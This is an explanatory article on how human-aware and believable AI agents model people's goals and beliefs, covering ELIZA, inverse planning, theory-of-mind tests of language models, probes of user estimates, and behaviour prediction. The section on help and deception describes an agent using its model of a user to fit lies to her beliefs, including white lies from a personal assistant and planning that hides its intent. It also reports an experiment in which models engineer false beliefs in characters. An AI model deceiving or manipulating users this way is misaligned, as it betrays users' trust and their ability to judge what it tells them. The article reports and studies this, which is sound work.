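# Believable and human-aware AI agents: how they model people, and the risks of over-trust and manipulation

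## What human-aware and believable agents are

A human-aware agent is a computer system or robot that considers what the people around it want, believe and expect when deciding how to pursue its goals. A believable agent is a computer character that seems to people to have its own goals, feelings and personality. Research on human-aware agents developed in planning and robotics, among engineers who wanted machines to work alongside people. The idea of believability came from animation, theatre and fiction, and entered computer science through work on interactive stories. Today's conversational assistants draw on both traditions. For example, the same product may infer what its user is trying to do and address that user as a friend.

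Human awareness, which concerns what a system computes about a person, is separate from believability, which concerns what a person experiences when dealing with the system.

### Modelling the other party

In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), the written version of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Kambhampati uses "human-aware" for goal-directed autonomous systems that can interact and collaborate with people. He thought the field had neglected such systems. Its celebrated machines either worked far from people, like the Mars rovers, or played against them, like the chess computer Deep Blue. Many early systems that did include people relied on them to do what the software could not, so the people had to be "AI-aware".

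Kambhampati starts with two people doing a job together. Each forms a rough idea of the other's goals and abilities, which psychologists call theory of mind. Someone carrying one end of a table has an idea of where her partner is heading and how much he can lift. She also has an idea of what he thinks she is doing, and she warns him before she does something he would not expect. Kambhampati argues that an artificial partner needs both kinds of idea, and he gives these models symbols. The superscript marks whom a model is about (R for the robot or other agent, H for the human), the subscript marks who holds it, and a tilde marks an estimate.

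| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $M^R$ | the agent's actual goals and capabilities |
| $M^H$ | the person's actual goals and capabilities |
| $\widetilde{M}_r^H$ | the agent's estimate of the person's goals and capabilities (the model of the person) |
| $M_h^R$ | the person's own idea of the agent's goals and capabilities (the model of the agent) |
| $\widetilde{M}_h^R$ | the agent's estimate of that idea |

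An ordinary planning program uses only $M^R$. If it also has a model of the person, it can plan to finish part of their task or to leave free a tool they are about to need. The last row of the table covers what the person expects of the robot. A kitchen robot might correctly predict that the cook wants the large knife and still frighten her by rushing up behind her with it, because its planning doesn't account for what she expects a robot to do. With an estimate of her expectations, it can approach in the way she expects, which researchers call explicable behaviour, or tell her beforehand why it won't.

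These models do not have to be detailed. Kambhampati allows for a spectrum from full causal descriptions of what a person can do, and with what effect, to shallow correlations learned from past interactions. Human awareness therefore comes in degrees, and a program with a crude but useful estimate of its user has some of it.

### Characters from the arts

The Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Joseph Bates, began in the late 1980s and aimed to let people take part in stories instead of only watching them. *Believable Agents* (1994), a short university survey, quotes Bates's description of what the characters in such stories must do: "provide the illusion of life, thus permitting the audience's suspension of disbelief". Bates and two of his students coined the term "believable agent" for their own discussions, as one of the students recalls in a doctoral thesis also titled *Believable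 Agents* (Loyall, 1997). The term spread after a symposium in 1994.

The Oz group called a character believable if it seemed lifelike and acted in ways that made sense for that character, as Bugs Bunny does. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1997) points out that many people mistakenly take "believable" to mean that an agent tells the truth or deserves trust.

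Loyall distinguishes believability from realism and intelligence. The Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston held that real deer in *Bambi* would have had so little acting potential that no one would have accepted them as characters; audiences believed in the drawings because they matched what people imagine a deer to be. The Flying Carpet in *Aladdin* has a definite personality even though it has no eyes, limbs or head. A believable agent also needs only enough intelligence to handle its routine activities and social encounters, and Elmer Fudd would not be the same character if he were clever.

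Making a character believable is harder in an interactive agent than in film, because the agent's designer cannot decide every situation the character will meet, as a screenwriter can. The designer has to supply some version of a whole personality in advance. Loyall lists requirements for such a personality, including emotion and social relationships.

Believable agents are also judged differently from human-aware ones. For Mateas, an agent is believable if its audience finds it believable. A human-aware agent's model of a person can be checked against what that person goes on to do, but there is no similar check for a character. A believable agent may have nothing inside it that resembles the feelings people see in it.

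### One assistant, built two ways

An assistant can model its user without seeming like a character. Suppose a calendar assistant with no name or voice has recorded that its user leaves at 5:50 p.m. on Thursdays to collect her child, that she hasn't opened the message moving her last meeting to 5:30, and that she expects it to ask before declining any meeting. It therefore puts the conflict at the top of her screen and offers two replies. To do this, it uses a model of the user and an estimate of her model of the assistant.

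In the other version the assistant is Morris, who hates early meetings, sulks when people reschedule and has a long-running feud with the office printer. He is funny, consistent and believable, and colleagues repeat his remarks. But he is not human-aware, because his software stores nothing about the user. He reads out the half-past-five meeting to her in the same aggrieved tone he uses with everybody else, and she doesn't find out about the clash until she is in the car park.

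Commercial assistants can be both believable and human-aware, which makes it easy to mistake one quality for the other. Neither a warm, characterful reply nor a bare interface is evidence of how accurately a system estimates the user's needs.

### ELIZA and the social response to machines

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to things that are not human. People do this even with simple technology. The best-known example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s.

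Weizenbaum (1966) set out to explain the ELIZA program so plainly that it would no longer seem magical. ELIZA scanned the user's typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried a list of templates attached to it. One template for "you" matched any sentence that had "you" somewhere in it and "me" later on. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA dropped the words before "you", swapped the pronouns, and put a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure would have worked as well with a nonsense verb in place of "hate". When a sentence had no keyword, the program printed a remark without content, such as "Please go on", or sometimes used a phrase it had stored from an earlier sentence containing "my".

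The most famous set of templates, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose. Speakers credit their partner with background knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reprinted the sample dialogue from the previous year's paper and wrote that readers who found it smooth had supplied the smoothness themselves, since every reply but the last responded only to the line just before it. He added that if the excuses a speaker must make for the partner become too many or contradict one another, the speaker's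 whole image of the partner may collapse.

Weizenbaum's papers do not support the popular story, repeated by Kambhampati, that ELIZA's first users took it for a real doctor and that he stopped the project in alarm. People trying ELIZA's DOCTOR script for the first time had instructions to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave that role. If they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked to try it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes the incident as computer science legend. Weizenbaum wrote of her in 1967, "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine." He also continued the work, writing a second ELIZA that replaced the first and could calculate. A colleague's script for it tutored students on how to synchronise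 distant clocks.

One remark lends the legend some support. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* reports that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human, though it gives no number and does not describe what the subjects had heard about the program beforehand. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, quotes his 1976 book, in which he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR and wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. He again uses the secretary as his example, but the example is weak, because someone typing about her private life in front of her employer has reason to want him to leave, whatever she thinks of the machine.

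Other parts of the record are also unreliable. According to the Eliza Archaeology project, later writers have often confused the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" of the published dialogue. The project's researchers also found archive versions of that dialogue with different lines and signs of editing by hand, so the widely reprinted version is an edited text. The evidence still supports a more modest claim than the legend, which is that people who knew they were dealing with a program could still treat the exchange as personal. Writers later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words.

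Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University extended the point beyond conversation programs in their research on computers as social actors. In Mateas's summary, they showed that users interpret what a computer does by the same social rules they apply to people, whether or not anyone designed it to seem human. Mateas concluded that because most designers had not planned for this, the "personality" users met in ordinary software was an accident, and that designers would do better to choose one. The finding does not establish whether users believe that computers have feelings, since a person can be polite to a machine without believing that it minds rudeness.

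Kambhampati thinks that people anthropomorphise a system most when it is emotional or social; nobody who saw Shakey, an early wheeled robot, assumed that it could play basketball. Mateas pointed to the Tamagotchi, a keyring-sized toy with three buttons and a small screen showing a bird-like creature that died if its owner neglected it. Japanese office workers took theirs to work to look after them. Mateas offered this as informal evidence and knew of no formal study. He suspected that the toy's constant physical presence mattered more than its very simple character.

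### From scripts to language models

ELIZA could produce only the replies its templates allowed. Most current assistants run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure repeats over an enormous quantity of text.

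That stage produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if the document were an exam paper. Because its training text includes letters, interviews and novels, it can write in the voice of almost any kind of speaker, and it has no settled voice of its own.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, and on judgements about which of several replies is better, until it follows instructions and answers in a preferred way. The model learns to produce more of whatever the judges tend to reward, including things nobody meant to reward.

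A company that offers the assistant can then place written instructions ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. These instructions may give the assistant a name, a tone, a job and a list of subjects to avoid. The same model can reply like a brisk travel agent under one set of instructions and like an affectionate companion under another. Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to an actor who depends on a script for his lines, and he kept the scripts separate from the program so that a user could swap one for another. Persona instructions, by contrast, describe a character but contain hardly any lines, so the model generates the words itself.

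This eases Loyall's problem of writing a personality for situations no author can foresee. It also gives up some predictability, which the Oz group valued. Mateas objected to characters whose behaviour emerges from low-level mechanisms because their authors could only guess what the characters would do. Much the same objection applies to a persona in a language model.

### The same model serves help and deception

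Weizenbaum wanted to make ELIZA more human-aware. The program discarded nearly everything its users typed, and he proposed having it build a model of the user. If a user said he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. In time it would also detect the user's contradictions and rationalisations, and Weizenbaum expected that its conversations would often turn into arguments.

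A system that can find the weak points in a person's reasoning can point them out or exploit them. Kambhampati traces this problem to human evolution, since people can lie largely because they can model what others have in mind. In his framework, an agent explains itself by finding a small set of changes $\mathcal{E}$ to the person's model of it, $M_h^R$, so that its behaviour makes sense under $M_h^R + \mathcal{E}$. In an honest explanation, those changes bring the person's model closer to the true one, $M^R$. If a false model replaces $M^R$, the same search produces a lie fitted to what the person already believes. His example is a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get her to eat healthily. His group also built a planning method that can produce either behaviour that is easy for an observer to interpret or behaviour that hides what the agent is doing.

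Removing the agent's model of its user is a poor remedy. Without that model, the calendar assistant could not have noticed that its user had missed the message about her meeting. Removing it would not guarantee honesty either, since DOCTOR misled people without modeling anyone. According to Weizenbaum, one of the program's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing its misunderstandings. A model of the person does, however, let a system select the falsehood that a particular user will accept.

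A theatre audience knows that the characters are not real and enjoys them anyway, and the Oz group designed believable agents for that kind of consent. Mateas contrasted this approach with the conversation programs of his day, many of which had been entered in contests to pass briefly for a human being. Users can enjoy an assistant's persona as a character or mistake it for a person, depending on what they understand about the assistant.

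Weizenbaum's remedy in the 1960s was to give ELIZA a new purpose, which was to reveal its misunderstandings instead of hiding them. The new version had a script that did this. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program first asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle, so the user could say no.

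## How an agent infers what a person wants and believes

Few agents start with as much information as the calendar assistant, which had a record of its user's Thursdays and could tell which messages she had opened. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, point out that a robot has no direct access to a teammate's goals, preferences or knowledge, and has to infer or learn them from what it observes. It can also ask. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, describe systems that refine their model of a person through her answers, criticisms and requests for explanation. But frequent questions add to the person's workload, so a useful partner has to learn much of this by watching.

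### Running a plan backwards

Inverse planning works out which goal probably lay behind a set of actions. It reverses what a planning program does, which is to work out which actions will reach a given goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another, but a machine can do the same calculation.

The agent begins with a list of goals the person might have, and gives each a prior probability, meaning its probability before the agent has watched her do anything. It then assumes that she acts roughly rationally, so that an action that takes her efficiently towards her goal is likelier than one that doesn't. This lets it compute how likely each action would be under each goal. When she acts, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the goals that made her behaviour likely:

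$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \;\propto\; P(g)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid g)$$

Here $g$ is a goal, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the actions so far, and $P(g)$ is the prior. The sign $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1 across all goals.

"Roughly rationally" needs a number, and the noisy-rational rule supplies one:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(a,g)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(a',g)\big)}$$

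$Q(a,g)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the goal is $g$, minus the effort still needed to reach it. The sum in the denominator runs over every action $a'$ the person could take at that moment, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta$ (beta) is the agent's assumption about how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, so her behaviour carries no information about her goal. As $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

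Suppose a woman gets up from her desk in an office where the coffee machine is to the left and the kettle is to the right. The agent initially assigns equal probability to her wanting coffee and wanting tea. A step towards her goal has a value of 1 and a step away has a value of 0. With $\beta = 2$, she steps left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, if she wants coffee, and 12% if she wants tea. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds that she wants coffee by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, each step multiplies them by only about 1.6.

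| | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a step left if she wants coffee | 88% | 62% |
| Chance of a step left if she wants tea | 12% | 38% |
| Probability of coffee after one step left | 88% | 62% |
| Probability of coffee after two steps left | 98% | 73% |

The two columns describe the same two steps. If people in this office behave as in the right-hand column, about 27 in every 100 who take two steps left want tea, while an agent using the left-hand column expects only 2. An agent that overrates people's rationality becomes overconfident, and it will do worst with someone who is tired or distracted. If it underrates their rationality, it keeps doubting after the person has made her goal plain.

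The agent cannot infer the true goal if it is missing from the list, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the woman is on her way to open a window, the agent will still divide all its probability between coffee and tea.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through simple mazes, each with three marked goals. At set points they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in the central wall gave a short cut to one of the goals. When the alien went around the wall instead, participants rated that goal less likely. The calculation predicts this, because an alien heading for that goal would have taken the short cut.

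The most successful version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal along the way. Its predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with a fixed goal, which had to treat every detour as noise, reached 0.82. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because a crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule and the most successful version gave similar answers on most paths, but differed where the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. In those cases, people used the whole path.

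The best-fitting $\beta$ fell from 2.0 in this experiment to 0.5 in a second one, in which participants judged the alien's goal at an earlier point on its path. The instructions for the second experiment said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led participants to assume a noisier alien. A designer therefore can't assume that a $\beta$ fitted in one setting will hold in another. The correlations measure agreement with human observers and don't show whether the same inferences would predict a real person's choices.

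### When the person is mistaken

The maze model assumes that the alien knows where everything is. People often don't, and psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to check whether a child understands this. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally has a false belief that the marble is still there. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced false-belief tasks in 1983. Children develop the ability to recognize false beliefs between the ages of four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

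When Sally walks to an empty basket, an agent that uses simple inverse planning wrongly infers that she doesn't want the marble or is behaving erratically. To do better, it has to infer her beliefs and desires together.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that infers what a person wants and believes, and tested it on a scenario in which a student looks for lunch. From his office he can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find a Mexican truck around the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

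For a single action, the calculation is:

$$\Pr(B_0, B_1, D, P, S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

$S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the student can see of it, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are his beliefs before and after looking, $D$ is his desires and $A$ is his action. The first factor on the right applies the noisy-rational rule again, this time to the world as he believes it to be. The second covers how what he sees changes his beliefs, the third covers what is in his line of sight, and the last is the observer's prior.

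Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were correlated at 0.72 for desires, but its belief estimates bore no relation to people's. A formula based only on the direction of the student's movements did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but clearly worse on desires (0.62). The case for joint inference is therefore that, of the three, only the full model matched people's judgements well on both.

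The calendar assistant faces the same problem. Its user hasn't declined the meeting that now starts at 5:30, though she has to leave at 5:50. She hasn't opened the message about the change, so she probably still believes the meeting starts at its original time. An assistant that assumed she knew about the change would instead conclude that she had decided to collect her child late.

### Language models and false-belief stories

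Inverse planning requires a designer to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance, which is feasible with three food trucks but much harder in an open conversation. A language model needs no such list because it has learned from an enormous amount of text about people who want things and are mistaken about them. Researchers began giving models the psychologists' stories to examine what they had learned.

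A false-belief story tests whether a system answers according to a character's belief when that belief is false. A correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it. The Sally-Anne story and its many variants appear in models' training text, so a model could answer correctly by recalling the pattern.

In an early dispute, Michal Kosinski reported that newer models could solve false-belief tasks, and Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small alterations that removed the false belief. For example, he made a bag transparent so that the character could see its contents regardless of the label. Models often failed these altered versions. James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people in 2024 and, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 passed the original task but that models did not always pass reformulated ones.

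A wrong answer about the transparent bag may have little to do with beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes an analysis that traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. A system that has only read about transparent bags may not work out that people can see through them. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) similarly links physical knowledge to reasoning about people, since to reason about a person's view, a system must understand how changes in the surroundings affect that view.

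More recent models have improved. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the leading models match humans on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the test format still disrupt their performance.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A human-aware agent has to behave suitably towards a person, but it rarely has to answer questions about where that person will look for something. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls stating what someone believes "literal" theory of mind and behaving in line with that statement "functional" theory of mind, and notes that an agent can do the first without the second. Yuling Gu and colleagues had tested for a similar gap in 2024 with SimpleToM.

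*Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could choose actions that fitted what a speaker meant in simulated everyday scenes. The researchers told the model what the characters believed, so it did not have to infer this, but it still failed to use the information consistently. This was true both for beliefs about the world and for beliefs about another person's beliefs. The result concerns one small model, and larger ones have since done much better on tasks that require action.

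*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test by having a model bring about a given belief in a character, rather than asking it what the character believed. For instance, to make a guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model could put the clock there while he watches, send him out of the room and then take it out. The model could move objects and direct characters between rooms, but it could not give them information. For each task, the researchers also wrote a matching story with questions about the same beliefs, and a model passed only if it answered all of them correctly.

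The table gives pass rates, calculated from the published counts, for the four strongest models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question | Brought the beliefs about by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

A question-and-answer test would have given a misleading ranking of these four models as partners. GPT-5 came last on the questions, but it was far ahead when the models had to act, and it was the only one to outperform the human participants. Its answers also did not reliably predict its actions. It succeeded at 74 tasks whose questions it had answered incorrectly and failed at 62 whose questions it had answered correctly.

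The comparison with people has limits. The 40 participants were recruited online after passing two easy screening tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display while the models used text. When the setting of a task changed, for example from a hotel to a military base, the participants' results varied less than the models' did. The simulated characters also did whatever they were told, which removes much of the difficulty of dealing with real people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform.

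Both the models and the people found true beliefs easier to create than false ones. Letting someone see what happened is enough to create a true belief, but creating a false one requires controlling what they don't see.

### Estimates of the user inside a language model

An assistant may also form an estimate of its user that never appears in its replies. To look for one, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a category, such as "older adult", from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new conversations, the activations contain information about the category.

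The method works for characters in stories as well as for users. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who trained probes on the activations of two small models as they read false-belief stories. The probes could distinguish what a character believed from what was true. Pushing the activations along directions the probes found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks not used to train the probes. The models' internal representation of what was true was fairly stable, but their representation of the character's belief shifted with changes of wording that should have made no difference, which fits the brittleness of their answers.

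In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chat model, for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned attribute. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained probes to predict the attribute from the model's activations at that point. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training.

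Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on counts of short word and letter sequences in the conversations, without using a language model. The classifier scored 98% for age and 97% for education, while the probes scored 98% and 96%. A user written to sound like a teenager uses a teenager's vocabulary, and a probe can detect that whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion about the user. The model may still have drawn one, but to find out from accuracy alone, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

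Changing the activations is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message. While the model generated its reply, they added a vector $v$ in the direction of a probe's weights to the activations $x$, giving $x + Nv$, where $N$ sets the strength of the change. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and produced two replies to each by shifting the activations in opposite directions. GPT-4 then judged which reply suited which kind of user, and was right for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After a shift towards a user of low socioeconomic status, its reply stated that there were no direct flights.

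Steering the model with a vector changes its answers and can change what it presents as fact, but it is less clear that this works by altering the model's estimate of the user. A vector associated with poverty might steer any text towards cheap things, whoever is asking.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to isolate a model's estimate of the user. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then compressed its activations $h$ from the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. A second copy of the model answered the same questions without seeing the conversation. Its only information about the user was those 128 numbers, which were added to its activations as $Bv$. The researchers adjusted the matrices $A$ and $B$ to bring the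 second copy's answers as close as possible to the first's.

The target here is the answer the model would give about the user, whether or not it is correct, and most of the relevant conversations were real ones or adversarial prompts rather than role-play. Editing the compressed numbers in Llama-3.1-8B changed 78% of its multiple-choice answers about the user to the intended ones, compared with 21% for pushing the full activations and 13% for a random push of the same size. Answers about attributes that nobody meant to change also changed 37% of the time. The advantage of editing the compressed numbers was smaller in the other two models. Most of these measurements concern answers to questions about the user, with a few examples of altered stories and recommendations. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the estimate of a user's intent could change whether the model refused an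 identical request.

Their comparison of training data supports the doubts about the earlier probes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on short introductions that gave cues to the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. When Holmov and colleagues built probes in that style, they scored about 0.98 on conversations with explicit cues, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural ones, so they are of little use with people who don't state these traits. Probes that used the compressed numbers scored about 0.67 on natural conversations.

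None of these scores shows that the estimates are correct for real people. Chen and colleagues tested this with 19 volunteers, who saw the model's estimates on a dashboard as they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But every volunteer had a degree, nearly all were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have scored at least 82%. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). The dashboard showed one man as female although he had said nothing about his gender, and when he asked what to wear to a party, the model kept suggesting dresses.

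## How well systems predict what people will do

Estimating what a person wants or believes is useful to an agent mainly because it helps predict what the person will do. Researchers test three kinds of prediction that are easy to confuse: how a group will respond on average, what a particular person will choose next, and what a partner will do in the middle of a shared task. A system can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

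A system can correctly forecast how many people will make each choice and still be wrong about most of them individually. Suppose 60 of 100 diners in a canteen will take soup and 40 will take salad. If the system expects 40 of the soup eaters to take salad and everyone else to take soup, its totals are exact, but it is wrong about 80 diners. The totals are enough for the manager who buys the ingredients, but an assistant that orders lunch for one diner needs to predict that person's choice. A robot working beside the cook faces a different problem, because what she does next depends partly on what the robot does.

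Group forecasts can also score well because groups resemble one another. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of respondents who would have to switch answers for the predicted results to match the real ones. On held-out questions from familiar kinds of survey, its specially trained system had an error of 4.5%, but using the national result instead gave an error of only 5.6%. The system did better at predicting the direction in which groups differ. It was right 84% of the time, against 77% for a statistical model built on demographics, with a prediction of no difference counted as half right. On new questions, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, was more accurate than the specialised system.

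### A partner's next move

The best-known early test of prediction in a shared task comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Micah Carroll and colleagues. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a small kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it, and both receive the same score.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained a neural network to predict a player's next move from the state of the kitchen, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained a second agent by trial and error with the cloned player as its partner, so that it learned to work around human habits, including inefficient ones. For comparison, they trained other agents only with copies of themselves. Those agents scored highly with each other but much worse with people. The agent trained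 with the cloned player generally did better with people.

Training an AI agent against copies of itself is fairly safe for a competitive game, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. It is riskier when the agent has to cooperate with a person. In a shared kitchen, a plan that depends on the other cook bringing an onion at exactly the right moment fails if she fetches a plate instead.

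Later work weakened the case for training agents on human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained many agents separately and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to play a cooking game with all of them. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained alongside an imitation of a human player, and they preferred it as a partner. Practice with varied partners made up for the lack of a specific model of people.

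Developers of assistants now face a similar problem, because they train and test assistants in conversations with users simulated by language models. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that these simulators tend to behave like one generic user, which leaves an assistant badly prepared for anyone else. To simulate individual users better, they had a language model read a real conversation and describe what the user wanted and, separately, how the user behaved, such as how they phrased requests and reacted to replies. A simulator used this description to hold the conversation again, and another model compared the result with the original. The first model then rewrote the description to correct the differences.

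The average resemblance score, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after one rewrite and to 6.1 after ten. A language model assigned these scores. Each description came from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce, so the scores don't show how well the simulator would predict the user's next conversation. But Mehri and colleagues also report better simulations on unfamiliar tasks.

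### Centaur and the next choice

Psychologists have usually written a separate mathematical model for each kind of experiment. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single system meant to replace these models by predicting behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

They began by turning 160 experiments into a text dataset, Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by just over 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then records what the participant saw, which key she pressed and what happened in each trial. In one experiment, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns how many points she has won or lost.

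The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They kept its existing parameters fixed and trained a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training, they scored only the model's predictions of the participants' responses, not its predictions of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

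They scored its predictions by negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which measures how much probability a model gave to what people actually did:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the choice a person made on trial $t$, $p_t(c_t)$ is the probability the model had given to that choice, and $T$ is the number of trials. A lower score is better. A model that gives the actual choice a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Reversing the logarithm turns a score back into a typical probability, so an NLL of 0.44 corresponds to about 64%.

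The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with psychologists' specialised models.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

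For the first row, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other rows are tests of generalisation. In one training task, people chose a spaceship, landed on a planet and asked an alien for treasure; the test used the same task with a story about magic carpets. The slot-machine experiments in the training data had two machines or more than three, but never exactly three. Psych-101 also contained no studies of logical reasoning.

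Centaur improved on Llama every time, but the logical-reasoning result is better evidence that the extra training helped than that Centaur predicts reasoning well. The items came from the American law school admission test, whose questions have five possible answers, and a model that gave each answer equal probability would score 1.61.

The specialised models were also at a disadvantage here because they had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to one participant and test it on the same participant's other choices.

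### What Centaur's critics dispute

Namazova and colleagues' larger objection was that when Centaur predicts a person's fiftieth choice, it has already been given her previous 49, which makes the task much easier than simulating her from the start. For example, if someone plays one slot machine 50 times and then a second one 50 times, the rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the rule had to build on its own predictions instead of her actual choices, it would never switch to the second machine.

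They therefore had Centaur generate its own sequences of choices. In one task, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through, which people usually notice after several trials. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. Llama 3.1 70B switched more convincingly, although its trial-by-trial predictions were worse. (The benchmark for this task was data from a standard learning model, not recordings of people.)

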